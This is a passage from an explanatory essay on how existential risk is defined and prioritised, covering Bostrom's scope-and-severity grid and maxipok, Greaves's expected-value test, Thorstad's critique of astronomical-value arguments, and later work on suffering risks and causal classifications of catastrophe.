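| The regime takes over | 100 | 5 | 95% lost: existential catastrophe |
| *Then either* the last chance of escape disappears | 5 | 0 | All the rest lost: another existential catastrophe |
| *or* humanity escapes | 5 | 100 | Twentyfold gain |

The takeover is a catastrophe even if an escape follows. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

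The definition also resolves another of Torres's worries, that a civilisation's collapse would not count as a *permanent* loss if it recovered after billions of years in ruins. The collapse still qualifies if most of the expected value has been lost. However, the same label can cover losses of very different absolute size. In this example, it applies both to the takeover, a loss of 95 points, and to closing off the last chance of escape, a loss of only 5.

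### Judging by results or by expectations

Greaves asks whether to judge an event by what it actually leads to (*ex post*) or by what one could expect of it (*ex ante*). She imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover is already an existential catastrophe if judged *ex ante*, but judged *ex post* it has about a 99% probability of being one, and people may have to wait a very long time to find out.

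If events are judged by their results, helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe. The help slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they have. One of the resulting descendants might found a permanent world tyranny a century later, in which case the good deed brought about an enormous loss. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd. Nobody could have predicted the outcome, and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster, so it gives no one a reason not to help.

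She prefers to judge by expectations, and turns the idea into a test. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is value, E(V) is its expected value on the present evidence, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left-hand side is the loss that C would cause. The bracket on the right is the loss that extinction would cause, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. With the invented values above, a tyranny with a 40% chance of escape would destroy 60% of expected value, enough to pass a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%.

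If life under the tyranny were worse than nonexistence, say −50 instead of 0, a takeover with a 5% chance of escape would reduce expected value from 100 to −42.5. That is a bigger loss than extinction, and Bostrom's "hellish" level is meant for such cases. But the test stops working for later events. Extinction would then be an improvement, so the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that changes nothing passes the test. Greaves says she is assuming that extinction would be enormously bad, and that anyone who rejects this assumption needs a different benchmark.

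The word "if" also needs care. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to remove, while the public still has reasonable hopes of overthrowing it. Then the public discovers the truth. Expectations collapse, so if "E(V if C)" means the expected value after *learning* that C has happened, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that it is only evidence of one. She therefore reads "if" causally. Discovering the secret doesn't cause the regime to be irremovable, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. (Philosophers call the first operation conditioning and the second counterfactual imaging.)

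Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Greaves considers using these too, but that would mean deciding which level of description, from chemistry to social science, supplies the relevant probabilities. She leans towards probabilities based on the evaluator's evidence.

Her analysis also applies to the word "potential" in Bostrom's definition. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a tyranny with a 1% chance of overthrow does not reduce it. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, this measure leaves out the failures that make a tyranny permanent. She concludes that the reading that works is expected value, so one might as well use that term.

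Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, after which life returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction. She thinks this case is too unrealistic to be worth including, so she restores permanence, and her preferred definition requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Presumably "permanent" also describes what one could expect at the time, since otherwise the tyranny with a small chance of escape would cause the same problem again. The grid also keeps the sadist case out of the existential-risk corner, because the suffering ends too soon to be pan-generational, even if the victims outnumber everyone who lives afterwards.

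### One scale or several

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose narrowing "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of human extinction. They found that people on both sides of the AI debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely, often as synonyms. They acknowledge that philosophers use the term "existential risk" more broadly, but the debate they are examining is mostly about extinction.

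Restricting "existential risk" to extinction would make the term clearer but leave permanent tyranny and unrecovered collapse without a shared name. Saying "extinction risk" when that is the subject, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend, would give the same clarity without this drawback. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, treats "extinction risk" and "existential risk" as related but separate terms and keeps Bostrom's wider definition for the latter.

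Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the wider category but separately track whether humans survive, whether they keep or can regain the capacity for a viable civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over its direction. Permanent loss of any of the three can be an existential outcome. The table compares the three approaches.

| Outcome | Extinction-centred usage | Bostrom's 2013 grid | Three separate measures |
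|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, leaving no successors | Existential | Existential-risk corner | Survival lost |
| Survivors never rebuild civilisation | Not existential | Existential-risk corner | Capacity lost, survival kept |
| People live in comfort but permanently lose control of their future | Not existential | Depends on how much value is lost | Agency lost, survival kept |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers after many generations | Not existential | Trans-generational | Capacity lost for a time |

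On a single severity scale, one analyst might call the comfortable but powerless future endurable because people are well off, while another might call it crushing because people have lost control. With separate measures, the analysts can agree on both facts before judging severity. They would still have to decide how much influence is "meaningful" and whose influence counts, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated way to measure influence.

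They also insist that a low chance of recovery is not the same as an irreversible loss. On their account, a tyranny with a slight chance of escape has *probably* led to permanent disempowerment, so they come closer to judging by the eventual outcome. Greaves, like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, would call the takeover an existential catastrophe as soon as it happened.

When outcomes are measured separately, their probabilities cannot simply be added, because the outcomes can overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident carried a 2% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of permanent collapse and a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment. The chance of at least one of these would be 10% if they never occurred together, but only 5% if extinction and collapse always came with disempowerment.

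The three measures also don't settle how to treat successors to humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki count biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Torres's wiser, kinder species would be a reason to revise it.

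## From a place on the grid to a priority

Bostrom uses the grid to compare risks as well as classify them. He argues that if two risks are equally probable, the one further towards the upper right is more serious. An existential risk is therefore more serious than any other kind of risk with the same probability.

This settles only some comparisons. Genocide (local, crushing) is more severe than a thinning ozone layer (global, endurable) but narrower in scope, so neither lies up and to the right of the other. The fifteen cells form 105 pairs. In 75 of them, one cell is at least as high as the other on both axes, and the ranking is clear. In the remaining 30, one risk has the wider scope and the other the greater severity. Ranking those would require a way to weigh scope against severity, which Bostrom doesn't offer.

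The corner cell appears in none of the 30 unranked pairs, so leaving those pairs unranked doesn't affect Bostrom's case for prioritizing existential risk. It would if the grid included the optional "hellish" column for states worse than death, because a hellish disaster that spared future generations would be more severe than human extinction but narrower in scope.

### How much worse is the corner?

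Comparing risks with different probabilities requires knowing how much worse one cell is than another, as well as which is worse. Bostrom thinks intuition is a poor guide to this, because people tend to imagine an existential catastrophe as only slightly worse than the worst disasters in history. On a graph of world population over the last century, the two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Holocaust barely show. An existential catastrophe would show clearly, but for Bostrom the main loss would be everything that could have come afterwards.

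Derek Parfit made a similar point by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

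In a population of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from the 99% war to extinction. If the people who would otherwise have been born also count, the second step is worse than the first, provided the survivors of the 99% war recover.

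Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then have the same expected value as saving 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million people.

He repeats the exercise for a civilisation that spreads through the reachable universe and runs most of its minds on computers. His lower bound for this future is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives the estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

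10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom describes the answer as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which would be only 10²⁰ lives. This understates his own result by a factor of ten billion, so the mistake doesn't weaken his argument, but it shows how hard it is to check numbers this large by intuition.

The two estimates support slightly different conclusions. Bostrom suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. With 10¹⁶ future lives, this is true only of reductions larger than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Only the larger estimates, which assume space settlement and digital minds, make it true of nearly any reduction, however small.

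Bostrom says these sums assume that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. They also assume that a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Anyone who sees no moral reason to bring happy people into existence will reject that last assumption and leave nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives out of the sums. In a footnote, Bostrom sets aside unresolved problems about infinite values and extremely small chances.

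Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from this arithmetic, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he doesn't treat it as an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, so the worst case always includes imminent extinction, and maximin would therefore recommend enjoying the present as if there were no future.

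Maxipok ranks actions by how much they raise the chance of an OK outcome, so risks in the existential corner of the grid do not always come first. If nobody can reduce one of these risks, it may deserve no effort. Preventing a lesser catastrophe may deserve a great deal of effort if that catastrophe would make an existential one more likely.

### If the danger never passes

The figure of 10⁸ lives assumes that humanity, after avoiding one catastrophe, survives for the full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts Bostrom's kind of ethics for the sake of argument, but disputes the combination of two beliefs that are often held together: that existential risk is very high, say 20% per century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

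Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, and the only existential catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is v for the century itself plus the expected value of everything after it. Multiplying the two gives fv, whatever the level of risk, so even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century of human life.

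| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.5v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.5v | v |

The last column shows, counterintuitively, that a given reduction in risk is worth less in a more dangerous world, because even if one catastrophe is averted, another will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

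Bostrom's figure of a billion people alive at any time makes v a billion hundred-year lives in this model. At 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. The whole difference comes from what the two assume about later centuries.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that Bostrom's reduction in risk is larger than it sounds. Bostrom's calculation requires an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the entire billion years, or ten million centuries. The chance of surviving that long reaches 10⁻⁸ only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) If the risk starts at 20% per century, each century must become about 100,000 times safer.

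One existential risk can also lower the value of preventing another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad includes the other existential risks and sets the total at 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health work. If the total risk is only 1% per century, the original figures barely change.

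Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. Even if the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one, the twentieth four hundred times, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century. The assumption that raises the value of the cut most is that the danger is temporary, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. If a 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, the same 10% cut is worth 160v. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth 3v.

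Thorstad doubts the danger will pass so quickly. People who hope humanity will grow wiser rarely explain how this would reduce risk by such a large factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed argument, based on an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

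But a defender of Bostrom doesn't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose the risk is now 20% per century, with a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after two centuries and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to surviving the full billion years.

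That seems a good answer to anyone who treats permanent high risk as a certainty. However, it makes the priority depend on an unlikely scenario of enormous value, which is the kind of case Bostrom set aside in his footnote. Relying on a 1% chance is not especially troubling, since people insure against less likely events, but relying on a one-in-a-trillion chance would be.

### Whose loss?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, reject the ethics that Thorstad was willing to grant. They argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the category to one group's idea of what is valuable. In Bostrom's case, they identify three beliefs: that transforming human beings through technology would be good, that a larger total of well-being is better, and that the far future should dominate present choices. They think few people hold all three.

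One of their examples is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definitions this is permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same cell as extinction in a nuclear war, though many people would call such a future a success.

Bostrom had already argued in 2013 that one needn't be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. Bostrom adds that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. He also argues that most people alive today might favour prevention if they thought it through, even if future people were given no say.

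These are good reasons to care about extinction, but weaker support for maxipok. Loyalty to a project does not involve multiplying by 10¹⁶, and Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk may vary a lot between moral theories. These reasons also apply to some kinds of existential risk better than others. Adams's project includes art, knowledge and a more just society, which could all continue for a billion years without much new technology.

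Bostrom's other reply is that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so humanity should keep its options open and improve its ability to judge between them. Ord similarly proposes that humanity first reach safety and then reflect at length on what to do with its future.

Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can decide which options to protect without some view of which futures are worth having. Protective measures can also close off options. Slowing down technology looks like a risk to someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology, while others see a risk in speeding it up. Worldwide surveillance might stop a small group from destroying civilisation, but it might also help an authoritarian state entrench itself.

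The wish to keep options open is a strong argument against extinction, which ends all of them, but it helps much less in judging a future that some people would choose and others would regard as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp would therefore study the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The probabilities would still not determine what to work on first, but separating them from the ethics would make the value judgements easier to see.

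### Losses too small for the corner

Maxipok divides all futures into those that are OK and those that are not. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that this can lead to bad decisions even for someone who cares above all about the long-term future.

They imagine a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, the choice looks like this:

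- Without the government, the expected value is 99% of 100, which is 99.
- With it, survival is certain but the future is worth 95.

Forming the government gains 1 point by preventing extinction and loses 5 by making the future poorer. A follower of maxipok would form it anyway, because both futures avoid existential catastrophe and the government makes survival more likely.

On Bostrom's grid, the example's lasting 5% loss is pan-generational but presumably endurable, so it belongs immediately to the left of the corner. The corner outranks that cell only when the probabilities are equal, and here extinction has a 1% probability while the loss is certain. The arithmetic that made extinction look so bad also applies to the neighbouring cell, since 5% of 10¹⁶ lives is still an enormous amount.

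MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok works only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless. They call this condition Dichotomy and consider several reasons for believing it. One is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. Another reason is that value may have an upper limit, which most decent futures would nearly reach. But they find it hard to believe that badness has a similar limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they were.

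A third possibility is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. Even then, different groups might divide the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the future could have any value between almost nothing and the maximum.

MacAskill and Assadi think that existential catastrophes may not be the only events whose effects last rather than wash out over time. In their view, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first division of territory in space might be permanent because star systems may be easy to defend. They would widen the priority from existential risks to "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

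A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post with the same argument, defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. The commenter suggests that most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. If that is right, maxipok covers most of what matters, and the world government is an unusual case. But there is little evidence about how often moderate losses could become permanent, and anyone facing such a choice would still do better to estimate the loss than to ask only whether the outcome was OK.

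### Outcomes worse than extinction

Researchers who study suffering risks, or s-risks, have a different objection to the grid's corner. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, defines these as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. He uses Bostrom's two axes to place the worst of them beyond extinction in both scope and severity. Like extinction, these outcomes would remove everything valuable, but they would also add severe suffering.

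*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) includes a small version of the grid with a hellish column. The column lists extended torture followed by death at the personal level and a "global hellscape", next to extinction, at the global level.

Under Bostrom's definition, extinction and a permanent hellscape are both existential, and maxipok treats them the same. Suppose one policy leaves a 2% risk of extinction and another leaves a 1% risk of a permanent hellscape. A follower of maxipok would choose the second. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the first policy has an expected value of 98. The second has the same expected value if the hellscape is worth −100, and a lower one if the hellscape is worse than that.

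Some terrible futures might not count as existential catastrophes. Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential, which would make it an OK outcome under maxipok.

Sotala and Gloor separate three kinds of outcome that people with different values would rank differently:

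- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, a fraction of the population suffers so much at some point that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a **net suffering outcome**, more people at some point have lives dominated by suffering than by happiness.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, this is true of everyone who will ever live, added together.

A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two in exchange for even more happiness, but never the third. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture could consider all three worse than extinction.

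These disagreements don't rule out cooperation. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one kind of risk without increasing the other, or that reduce both. Daniel thinks some work on AI safety qualifies. He considers disaster shelters less useful because they help people survive without doing much to improve the future that follows.

Daniel also rejects the argument that s-risks must come first because they are the worst risks. Scope and severity leave out how probable a risk is, how easy it is to reduce, and how many people are already working on it. If s-risks, or any other risks in the corner, were impossible, or if nobody could do anything about them, their position on the grid would be no reason to work on them.

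### Causes and points of prevention

Bostrom's grid has little to offer on how to reduce a risk, because it sorts outcomes by their consequences. An asteroid that kills everyone and an engineered virus that kills everyone share a cell, but preventing them takes different skills. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, sort catastrophes by how they happen instead. They describe each scenario in terms of three things:

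- a critical system that fails, such as the food supply;
- a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world;
- a failure to prevent the harm or limit it.

A large asteroid, for example, throws up dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food system. Prevention fails in this case because nobody could deflect the asteroid.

A volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could both cause famine by blocking sunlight. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest considering ways to produce food without sunlight, which could help after either disaster. A planner who looked at each hazard separately might underrate this measure. They add that usefulness against several risks doesn't automatically make a measure a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster still matter.

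Cremer and Kemp go further and call it naive to ask whether a hazard such as climate change "is" an existential risk. Because hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society, Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes. A hazard that would never reach the existential corner of the grid by itself could then still be worth reducing because it makes extinction more likely.

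Causes can differ even when the hazard and the death toll are the same. Avin and colleagues contrast a pandemic that begins because of underinvestment in veterinary surveillance with one that escapes from a research laboratory. Both could fall in the same cell of Bostrom's grid, but preventing the first means monitoring animals for disease and preventing the second means improving laboratory safety.
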